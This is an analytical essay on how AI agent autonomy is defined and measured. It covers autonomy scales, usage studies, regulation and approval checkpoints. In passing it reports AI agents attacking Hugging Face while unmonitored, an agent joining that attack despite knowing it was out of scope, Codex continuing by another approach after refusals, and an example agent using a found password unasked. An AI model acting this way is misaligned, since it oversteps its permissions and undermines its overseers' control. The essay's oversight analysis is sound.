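The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days while nobody read their messages, although OpenAI could have shut them down at any time. Whether they were highly autonomous depends on how autonomy is defined. Here, autonomy means how little a person is involved in a run, while human direction means the share of the run's decisions that a person makes or specifically determines. More autonomy usually means less human direction, but someone who writes three pages of exact instructions and then goes home directs much of the run without being involved in it.

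### Autonomy, agency, capability and latitude

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a developer's choice about how much an agent needs its user's involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats it as a feature of each deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product. An agent's designed autonomy can differ from its autonomy in use. The design of the agent MJ Rathbun, for example, allowed its operator to answer its questions, but the operator told it not to ask any.

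Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible user. By their definition, a subagent that checks every edit with its orchestrator has low autonomy, even if no person is involved. Under a definition that counts only people as users, it would be highly autonomous.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, a capacity that depends partly on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs calculations all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

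Capability is how well an agent performs on tests. A model that could repair the nightly tests alone still has little autonomy if its harness makes it ask permission before every command, and a much weaker model can rename files unsupervised. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are insufficient by themselves because they don't record how much human involvement an agent asks for.

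Latitude, or what an agent may do without asking, doesn't determine autonomy. An agent permitted to run any command may still stop every few minutes to ask which fix the person prefers, while one confined to a single folder may work for a week without anyone checking on it.

Agency, capability and latitude can also vary independently. Giving an agent a tool that needs approval for every use increases its agency but not its latitude. A model with little capability has wide latitude if it has an administrator's password, and a very capable model has little agency if its only tool is a calculator.

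### From ten levels to five roles

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed ten levels. Later researchers revised the wording, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) gives a version of it, shortened here:

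1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It informs the person only if asked.
9. It informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

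The scale describes who handles a single decision and whether the person hears about it, while Feng and colleagues' five levels describe the user's role in a whole task. They illustrate the levels with one research request, changing only what the user does and keeping the model, tools and environment the same. The table applies their roles to the failing tests.

| Level and role | What the user does | In the failing-tests example |
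|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and drives the work, with help on request | Reads the log and asks the agent to explain one line |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Adapts the main code while the agent updates the other twelve files |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Tells the agent which kind of remedy the team prefers |
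| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Approves or refuses the database login |
| 5. Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Reads afterwards that the agent logged in |

The agent asks consultants and approvers for different things. In the research example, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a bullet-point format and asks the user to confirm it.

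The two scales overlap only roughly. Sheridan and Verplank's fifth level resembles the approver's role, except that the person approves every suggestion, not just the consequential ones. Their scale has no level at which the computer asks for information it lacks, and providing that information is much of what a consultant does. The five roles have no equivalent of the timed veto. The agents on OpenAI's message board adopted something like it, but the vetoes came from other agents.

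The older scale also assumes that more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rejects this and puts automation and control on separate axes, so a system can be high on both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had earlier refined the scale by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A team could let its agent read any log and compare remedies without supervision but have a person choose the remedy, a division that a single number for the whole run would not show.

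Researchers have adopted the five roles quickly, with small changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents deployed agents, describes level 4 as interaction only when the agent is blocked. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes it as asking for approval in specified risk scenarios. Feng and colleagues include both conditions. The difference matters at step 4 of the example, because an agent that has found a working password isn't blocked and so has no reason to ask under the Index's wording.

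At Level 5, the user can't take part except by switching the agent off. Claude Code can't qualify, because its user can always type a correction. But if a failed test starts an agent while its users are asleep, it runs without anyone's involvement until one of them wakes up, whatever level its developer designed it for.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then feedback, and so on until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. They suggest that an outside body could use such tests to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. However, the test makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability, because an agent with a better model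 would need less help and so move up a level, even if its developer hadn't changed when it stops to ask.

### The EU definition and the word "infers"

The European Union's AI Act includes autonomy in its legal definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and requires that such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act doesn't require the system to reason while it runs, as reasoning models do.

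In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "infers how to" refers to the building phase, before anyone uses the system. The phrase covers machine learning, where a system learns from data how to achieve an objective, and older methods in which experts write rules for the system to apply. One of the Commission's examples, a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled, needs no reasoning text to sort an email.

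The Commission also uses "inference" for the process of obtaining outputs, mostly while the system is in use. This is close to the technical sense of running a trained model, and it doesn't require intermediate text either. The guidelines state that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand" because the capacity to generate outputs is key to autonomy. A spam filter has that capacity too, so the statement is not official support for the idea that reasoning makes agents autonomous.

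The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet, because it excludes only systems that work entirely under manual human control. A system passes if it can produce an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly, even when a person supplied the input. A chatbot that answers one question and a coding agent that works alone all day therefore both pass. The definition helps determine which systems the Act covers, but it doesn't measure how much a person directs any of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and Conventus Law's commentary on them, *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, calls the definition opaque and says the Commission has made it even less clear.

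### Four measures

Researchers have tried several ways to measure how much people direct agents in practice. Each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | How long the agent works before it stops or the person steps in | How many choices it made, and whether anyone was watching |
| Actions per human prompt | Tool calls between one message from the person and the next | How much each action matters, and how exact the prompt was |
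| Share of decisions made by the person | Who made each choice that appears in the record | Options that nobody wrote down, and the relative importance of choices |
| Rated independence of single actions | How closely one tool call follows an explicit instruction | How actions add up, and any review outside the record |

The time between human inputs is not a reliable measure of how many decisions an agent makes. An agent that starts a slow set of tests and waits 40 minutes for the results has made only one decision. The interval is also shorter for the same work if the model is faster or the agent divides the work among subagents. Action counts don't reflect how much each action matters, so reading thirty files counts thirty times as much as sending one payment.

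### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Anthropic's February study measured the time between inputs and how independent single actions were. The times came from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. The independence ratings came from 998,481 tool calls on its public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same run, so it rated each call separately.

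A turn lasted from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have brought in different kinds of work, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

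The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The smoothness is weak evidence for this, because the published curve is a seven-day average and a gradual switch to each new model would also have hidden any jumps. The later fall is better evidence that the figure depends on who is using the product and for what. METR's time horizons can't settle the matter, because they are measured in human working time.

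Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Small, well-defined jobs such as restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, and routine checks of a system's health averaged 8.0.

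The autonomy ratings seem to reflect whether a person prompted an action more than how much judgement it took. A health check probably outscores a bug fix because nobody asks for it at the time, although it usually involves fewer choices. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy, although calendar programs have done that for decades. The ratings are also separate from risk, which Claude scored on the same scale. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk, among the highest, but only 2.9 for autonomy.

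Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic uses the scores only to compare actions. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

### Anthropic's June 2026 study

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how much people direct Claude Code, using about 400,000 interactive sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the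 execution decisions.

A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Claude still took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The number of actions is only a rough measure of how much the user directs, because it only doubles between these very different kinds of session.

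People with more expertise in the task got more work from each prompt. Claude took about five actions and wrote 600 words per prompt for novices, against 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. The experts' longer runs also came with better direction, since the classifier rated people as experts partly for framing their directions precisely and telling Claude what to verify. Judged by actions per prompt alone, they would seem to direct less than novices. The ten-level scale leaves out this combination of high automation and high control.

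The raw gap overstates the effect of expertise. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

Sessions by more expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the person had achieved their aim and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28–33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by novices ended in failure with no code written, against 5–7% for everyone else. A professional background in software mattered less. People in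 software jobs had verified success in 30% of sessions, and people in other occupations in 26%. However, the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so a session that goes badly may make its user look less expert.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Both studies cover a single company's products, and both rely on a model to classify sessions. Anthropic checked some of its June classifications against automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes, but the logs don't record whose idea a change was. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard.

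If Claude proposes three approaches and the user replies "the second one", the user has chosen from options that Claude decided on. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) that in many cases nobody can work out afterwards which contributions came from the person and which from the machine, because each responds to the other. If they are right, better classifiers would improve the 70% figure only up to a point.

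The June study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. This omission matters more than the classifier's errors because a person is least likely to be making decisions in those runs. The study's averages therefore probably overstate how much people direct agents overall.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides later, independent data. The Stanford team had collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects by September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most turns were short and a few were very long. The 99.9th percentile was higher than Anthropic's, which may mean that the longest turns kept getting longer after February. The difference could also arise because the *SWE-chat* data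 come from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs.

Baumann and colleagues also found that in 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed to the project, which they call vibe coding. In 25%, the person wrote all of it. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. A person who writes no code can still decide a lot about it. Even in vibe-coding sessions, the most common type of user was one they call an expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. A language model assigned these types, so they are less certain than the durations, which come directly from the logs.

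The decisions are harder to count when the agent delegates tasks to subagents, which it did at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions.

### Deciding the goal but not the means

In the failing-tests example, the person set the goal, and the agent chose the remedy, decided to use the password and decided when to stop. If all of these count as planning decisions, the person made one of the four, or 25%, and none of the execution decisions. The average share of planning decisions made by people in the June study was 70%, which suggests that people usually give more direction than a single short instruction.

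Mukherjee and Chang hold that current agents fall short of true autonomy because people set their goals and constraints. When someone uses a research agent, the agent chooses which sources to trust and how to structure the report, but the user supplies the reason for the research, sets its direction and decides what to do with the results. Managers often direct people in the same way, by asking for a report without choosing its sources.

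An agent's choice of means can change the goal. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent that is asked for a climate report and shifts its focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to climate change. An agent asked to repair code would change the goal in a similar way if it skipped the failing test.

Setting a goal therefore counts as directing, but it directs later choices only as far as it rules options out. "Find out why and fix it" rules out ignoring the failure and, on any sensible reading, skipping the test. It leaves open whether to keep the old library or adapt the code, and the person may have been happy to let the agent choose. But they can't have knowingly left the decision about the password to the agent, because they didn't know the work would involve a database. Counting decisions doesn't capture this difference between the remedy and the password.

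At the step 6 review, the person can still reject the change and ask for the old library instead, so the agent's choice of fix was only provisional. But if the agent used the password at step 4, rejecting the code won't undo the login.

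## Whether reasoning is the source of autonomy

In the failing-tests example, the agent chose to adapt the code and use the password without anyone telling it to. An argument that inference-time reasoning is a source of autonomy can start from steps like these:

1. After the instruction, the right next action depends on inputs that did not exist when the person gave it.
2. Neither the person nor fixed code selects that action. The model does, while it is running.
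3. Better reasoning widens the range of situations the system can handle without returning to the person.

Inference-time reasoning is therefore a source of autonomy, though not necessarily the only one. A critic can't refute this by showing that training, software or permissions also matter. The critic has to show that reasoning adds nothing beyond these other sources.

Some definitions of autonomy include planning, so reasoning obviously contributes to autonomy under them. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Department of Defense, says an autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them. It calls a system that only follows prescriptive rules automated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) defines agentic AI by its capacity to break a high-level objective into subtasks without a person prompting each step. By contrast,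 *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook section, calls an agent autonomous if it acts in the world without human intervention, which a thermostat does. The claim that reasoning is the source of autonomy is worth testing only on a definition that leaves planning out, such as one based on human involvement.

### Inputs that nobody foresaw

Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. The log and the password already existed when the person wrote the instruction, but the person hadn't seen them and they weren't in the context. The premise also doesn't distinguish agents from much simpler machines, since a thermostat's next action depends on a temperature that didn't exist when someone set the dial.

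The thermostat's designer, however, had already decided what it should do at every temperature, while nobody had decided what the agent should do if it found a database password. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig use two insects to show what happens when a fixed rule is applied to an input it doesn't cover. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and mimes plugging the nest. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. Both insects manage without supervision as long as the world matches the assumptions that evolution built into them.

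In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish independent execution from adaptability. Independent execution is how far a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention, and adaptability is how well it reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. A thermostat has a lot of independent execution but almost no adaptability. The argument that reasoning is the source of autonomy concerns systems that have both, because they act without a person on inputs that nobody foresaw.

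The line between foreseen and unforeseen inputs isn't sharp. A model's training data probably include thousands of discussions of library changes that broke someone's tests, so a situation that surprises the person may be routine for the model.

### What training had already fixed

That familiarity leads to the main objection to premise 2. The company that trained the model set its parameters before anyone wrote the instruction, and everything the model does follows from those parameters, the context and random sampling. On this view, the model selects an action only in the sense that a thermostat does, and the real source of its behaviour is training. The objection gains support from Russell and Norvig, who hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. An agent that repairs the code with a fix it learned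 in training would be less autonomous on that definition.

Training fixes how the model responds to contexts, but not which contexts it will meet. Last night's log, for instance, reached it only during the run. That alone doesn't distinguish the model from a thermostat, whose rule also exists before the temperature it responds to. But the thermostat's designer can predict what it will do at 15 degrees, while nobody at the company that trained the model could predict what it would do about this team's password without running it.

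Training explains general tendencies, such as the rise in specification gaming after reinforcement learning. An explanation of why this agent used this password must also include the failed test, the file the agent read and the steps it took to connect them.

A harder version of the objection is that developers can move reasoning from the run into training. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes in-context reasoning, which uses more computation during a run without changing the model's parameters, from post-training reasoning, which stores successful patterns in the parameters. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes how an agent can turn the first into the second by searching for a good sequence of steps, then adjusting its language model to produce the whole sequence at once. The agent could then act just as independently without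 the search.

Written reasoning is therefore not necessary for any particular action, and newer models do much of their multi-step work without it. But the stored pattern helps only in situations similar enough to the one that produced it. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent would probably have to go back to working out what to do.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Premise 3 faces a different objection. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a deliberate design decision and not an inevitable result of greater capability. If a developer can move one model through all five of their levels of autonomy by changing the software around it, the autonomy seems to come from that software.

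Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this idea into a review procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5. The rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. They then consider the risk and lower the autonomy level if the risk is too high. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person calls the system for each task, the system needs a redesign.

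In this scheme an advanced coding agent rates C4, so reviewers could allow it up to A4. At that level, people set the goal, the success criteria and the limits in advance but don't approve individual actions. Reviewers could also hold the agent to A3, where its actions need human approval, reversibility or some other way to limit harm.

The scheme supports Feng and colleagues, since the same agent can run at different levels. But it also supports premise 3, because permission can't take a system above its capability rating, and every rating from C3 up requires reasoning and planning. This limit comes from Zheng and colleagues' definitions, not from an experiment, but it is plausible, since a weak model won't fix a team's tests even if it has complete freedom.

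A simple calculation shows how capability and permission combine. Suppose a run involves 20 decisions. At each one, the agent can cope with the situation with probability k, and the rules let it proceed without asking with probability m. If all of these are independent, the chance that it finishes without returning to a person is:

P(no return) = (k × m)^20

| | Agent copes 90% of the time | Agent copes 99% of the time |
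|---|---|---|
| Never has to ask (m = 1) | 12% | 82% |
| Has to ask at one decision in five (m = 0.8) | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Better reasoning makes a large difference to how often the agent finishes alone when the rules are loose, but little difference when they are strict, because the agent nearly always has to come back to the person anyway. Researchers who study permissive products will therefore tend to credit the model for the agent's autonomy, while those who study tightly controlled products will tend to credit the permissions. The figures are invented, and they assume that an agent returns to the person when it can't cope, though a real agent may keep going and make mistakes.

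The two factors also affect each other. Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as reliable enough that, in certain circumstances, a reasonable user could trust them to act alone. A team that sees its agent reason well has grounds to let it make edits without checking each one. That permission directly gives the agent more autonomy, but the team gave it partly because of the agent's reasoning. Such trust could take time to build, and Anthropic lists users' growing trust among the possible reasons the longest Claude Code turns lengthened gradually.

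### Four cases

Comparing systems that have reasoning, latitude or both helps to separate necessary conditions from sufficient ones.

| Case | Reasoning during the run | Latitude | What it does without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | One switch | Controls the heating for years |
| Model working on a theorem | An hour of it | None, since it has no tools | Writes a proof that changes nothing until someone reads it |
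| AutoGPT in 2023 | Prompted, by a model without reasoning training | Wide, if the user allowed it | Chooses actions in a loop, often badly |
| Present coding agent | Trained and often long | Set by its permissions and tools | Works through many obstacles that nobody foresaw |

The thermostat shows that reasoning isn't necessary for acting without a person. It doesn't show whether reasoning is necessary for handling unforeseen inputs, because a thermostat can't respond to them. If someone leaves a window open, for example, it keeps heating the room while the warm air escapes.

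The theorem case shows that reasoning isn't sufficient for autonomous action. In an hour, the model might try a dozen approaches and drop most of them, without anyone choosing them for it. Its thinking is autonomous in that sense, but it takes no action outside its own text. *Against Coercion* (2026) contrasts this with animals, where any creature that can plan can also start an action. In a language model the two abilities are separate, so it can analyse a problem deeply in text and remain passive.

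AutoGPT was an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with tools such as web search and file access. GPT-4 came before the reinforcement learning that produced o1, so AutoGPT shows that a model doesn't need trained reasoning to choose actions in a loop. But its prompt told the model to write down its thoughts and a plan with each command, which made it an early example of inference-time reasoning. It therefore doesn't prove that reasoning is unnecessary, though critics of the argument sometimes say it does. AutoGPT also tended to get stuck or repeat itself, so users who left it alone often found that it had achieved little.

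Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is a better counterexample. Shavit and colleagues count it as an agentic system that did not explicitly reason through language. It calculated its moves during the game, including in positions its programmers had never seen. A system can therefore respond well to unforeseen inputs without writing any reasoning, at least in chess. Programmers can specify every legal chess move and what counts as winning, but nobody can write such a list for repairing a company's software.

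Today's coding agent has both reasoning and latitude, so it can't show which one matters. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* attributes an agent's behaviour to the model, harness, tools and environment working together. Removing or replacing one part at a time is more informative. Without its tools, the coding agent is like the model with the theorem. With fixed rules in place of its model, it is a workflow and, like the wasp, fails when something unexpected happens. With GPT-4 in place of its model, it resembles AutoGPT, though harnesses and tools have also improved since 2023.

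The cases support a narrower conclusion than the original argument. Inference-time reasoning is one source of autonomy on unforeseen inputs, but only where the agent has permission to act on its conclusions. To handle such inputs well, a system has to work out a response during the run. It can do this without written reasoning, but the experiments on long tasks indicate that in open-ended work, writing out its reasoning lets a model get further before it fails.

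### When reasoning leads an agent to ask

Reasoning can also reduce autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its model's reasoning to decide when to consult the user. At step 4 of the example, a careful agent might work out that the password could belong to an engineer, notice that nothing in the file confirms this or rules it out, and ask the user. A weaker agent might log in without considering whose password it was.

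*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with roughly this weakness. They sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The study places them at level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5. An agent at level 3 can also recognise these situations and hand control to a person before it gets into trouble.

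Mirsky's scale thus rates the agent that asks as more autonomous, even though asking requires more human involvement. This apparent contradiction mostly disappears over a longer period. A question makes the agent less autonomous in that run, but a team that trusts its agent to ask at the right moments can leave it alone the rest of the time.

However, more reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask more questions. It can also lead an agent that has doubts to go ahead anyway, as it did for the one that knew the Hugging Face attack was out of scope and joined because its peers had. Whether an agent asks about a doubt depends partly on its training and partly on whether the harness gives it anyone to ask.

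### Inference compute as a regulatory measure

If reasoning helps make agents autonomous, a regulator might try to limit autonomy by limiting inference compute, the amount of computation a system uses while it runs. The EU's AI Act offers a precedent. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, thinks that training compute alone misses agents that gain much of their ability during a run. But he also considers inference compute an insufficient basis for regulation, for four reasons.

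Limiting the inference compute an agent can use in each run has four problems. First, researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the gain depends on the method, the task and the model. Second, several people can run the same agent in parallel. If each copy had a 1% chance of finding a loophole, 100 independent copies would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, even if every copy stayed within its limit. Third, it's often unclear what counts as one run, since an agent can save its results for another agent to use later. Fourth, an agent that keeps learning can store what it worked out in its parameters and afterwards do the same thing with little computation.

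Osogami proposes limiting actions instead. A developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent can take, how many it may take in a row before a person intervenes, and what evidence supports the safety of shorter sequences. In the simplest version, the agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. The count could cover only actions with tangible effects, such as operating a device or contacting a person, and leave out the tokens the agent generates while reasoning.

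Osogami's concern is the risk of human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but most of his reasons also count against using the amount of reasoning to measure autonomy. In the theorem case, an hour of reasoning comes with no actions at all. One coding agent may write a thousand tokens before deciding to ask for help, while another may need only ten to decide to delete a folder. Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because one token from a well-trained model may accomplish more than several from a weaker one. Osogami writes that strong reasoning typically comes from inference compute rather than training compute, but this understates the role of training. In the addition experiments, prompting ordinary models to reason helped them less than reinforcement learning did.

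Counting actions is closer to what autonomy means, but there are too many possible sequences of actions to test. An agent with 10 possible actions has 10^20 possible sequences of 20, so a regulator would have to assume that the untested sequences resemble the tested ones. Osogami accepts that the length of a sequence is not a direct proxy for risk. The count also depends on what a developer calls one action, since a coding agent can write a script that makes a thousand changes and run it with a single command.

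Osogami would jointly count the actions of agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents that start collaborating by chance. OpenAI's agents started collaborating in much this way before the Hugging Face attack.

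## Approvals, questions and interruptions

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes, but this helps only if the person then pays attention. A person can change a run before an action takes effect by agreeing on a plan, approving the action, answering the agent's question or interrupting. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses to obtain permission, clarification or other input. Interruptions don't fit that definition because the agent keeps working unless the person sees a reason to stop it.

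| | Who starts it | What the person sees | If nobody answers | In the failing-tests example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Either side | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent usually waits | Choosing a remedy at step 2 |
| Approval | The harness, when a rule applies | The action, often as a raw command | Depends on the settings | Allowing the database login at step 4 |
| Question | The model | A question, sometimes with options | The run usually waits | Saying whose password it is at step 4 |
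| Interruption | The person | Whatever the agent has displayed so far | The run continues | Stopping the subagent at step 5 |

### What each one can catch

At step 0 of the example, the agent could plan little more than "read the log and fix the cause". After step 1, it could list the three remedies and let the person pick one, but the plan still wouldn't include the password, because the agent hadn't found it yet. Someone who approves the plan at step 2 has therefore not approved the login at step 4.

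An approval request comes later and concerns one specific action, but the person may not be able to tell what that action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. At step 4, the request might show a database command without showing where the agent found the password.

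A refusal doesn't always stop an agent from trying another approach, either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had turned down several requests from Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had set. The researchers want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, if the person in the example refused the login, the agent might reasonably look for a different password.

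A model can learn things by asking a question that it wouldn't learn from having an action approved or refused. Asking "Is this password meant for the tests?" would probably have resolved step 4 in one exchange. But the model has to recognise that it has something to ask.

A person can interrupt an agent by cancelling the current action, typing a correction or taking over the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI's Operator, which let users take control of the agent's browser. Timing limits what an interruption can achieve. Someone watching step 5 could stop the subagent after three files, but the login at step 4 might take only a second. The agent may also fail to recover after an interruption. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a developer reported having to stop an agent, rewrite the prompt and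 start again because redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track.

### When nobody answers

HiveMQ sells software that connects industrial equipment, and developers can use it to build agents that adjust machines. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent doesn't request approval unless someone configures it to. If a developer turns approval on but leaves the other settings alone, the agent waits five minutes for approval, then acts as if a person had given it.

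HiveMQ also offers a stricter level called "controlled", in which, it says, an agent acts only after explicit approval. But the fallback to "continue" applies to every level, so the company tells developers to set controlled actions to "reject". A developer who overlooked that setting could wrongly believe that an action won't go ahead if nobody responds.

Other vendors chose the opposite default. The access-control product Permit.io automatically rejects a request if no one decides on it within five minutes, according to its documentation page *human in the loop*. Elastic's *wait for approval* gives people 24 hours, after which the step fails.

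Rejecting an unanswered request isn't always safer. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent asks to stop a production line because of failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the line keeps running and may go on making faulty products. For the database login, rejection is clearly better. If the tests fail at 3 a.m. while the team is asleep, waiting until morning does little harm, and letting the agent continue after five minutes would reduce the approval to a short delay. HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only during staffed hours. It also allows a short limit followed by "continue", but only where going ahead without approval is acceptable.

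### When asking is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that an action is unwanted, d the probability that the person notices, L the loss avoided by stopping it, and c the cost of interrupting the person. Asking pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of actions of some kind are unwanted, each unwanted action would cost 500 dollars, and interrupting a person for approval costs 2 dollars. If the person notices half of the unwanted actions, asking saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 dollars on average, which is more than the interruption costs. Asking breaks even when the person notices 20% of them, so it isn't worth it with a tired reviewer who notices only 10%, where it saves 1 dollar.

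The number of requests can affect d, the chance that the person notices a problem. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with the same possible loss. Ten carry the 2% risk, and the other 90 carry a risk of 0.1%. Asking about only the ten costs 20 dollars and saves an average of 50 dollars if the person still notices half the problems. Asking about all 100 costs 200 dollars, and if that many requests reduce d to 10%, the average savings fall to 14.50 dollars.

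To ask for approval selectively, the harness or model has to identify which actions are risky. HiveMQ lets a developer require approval only when the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. This works badly when the model is confident and wrong, which one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said happens about 10% of the time when an agent explains itself. An agent that wrongly assumes the password is there for the tests would not report low confidence.

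How well a system selects cases for review can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The formula leaves out good actions that people refuse by mistake. It also uses the same penalty for every interruption, although an agent that waits overnight for an answer may lose a night's work.

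### Measuring whether people notice

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured something close to d. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through the same simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve or reject each action separately. Yan's figures imply that this group let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, so d was about 60%.

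That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because more than a third of the actions were overreach and people had plenty of chances to become suspicious. It may also be too low in one respect, since some people may have noticed an extra action and been happy with it.

A second group relied on a model to review each action, and about 46% of overreaching actions went ahead. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, letting through about 60%. It had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions during the run. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

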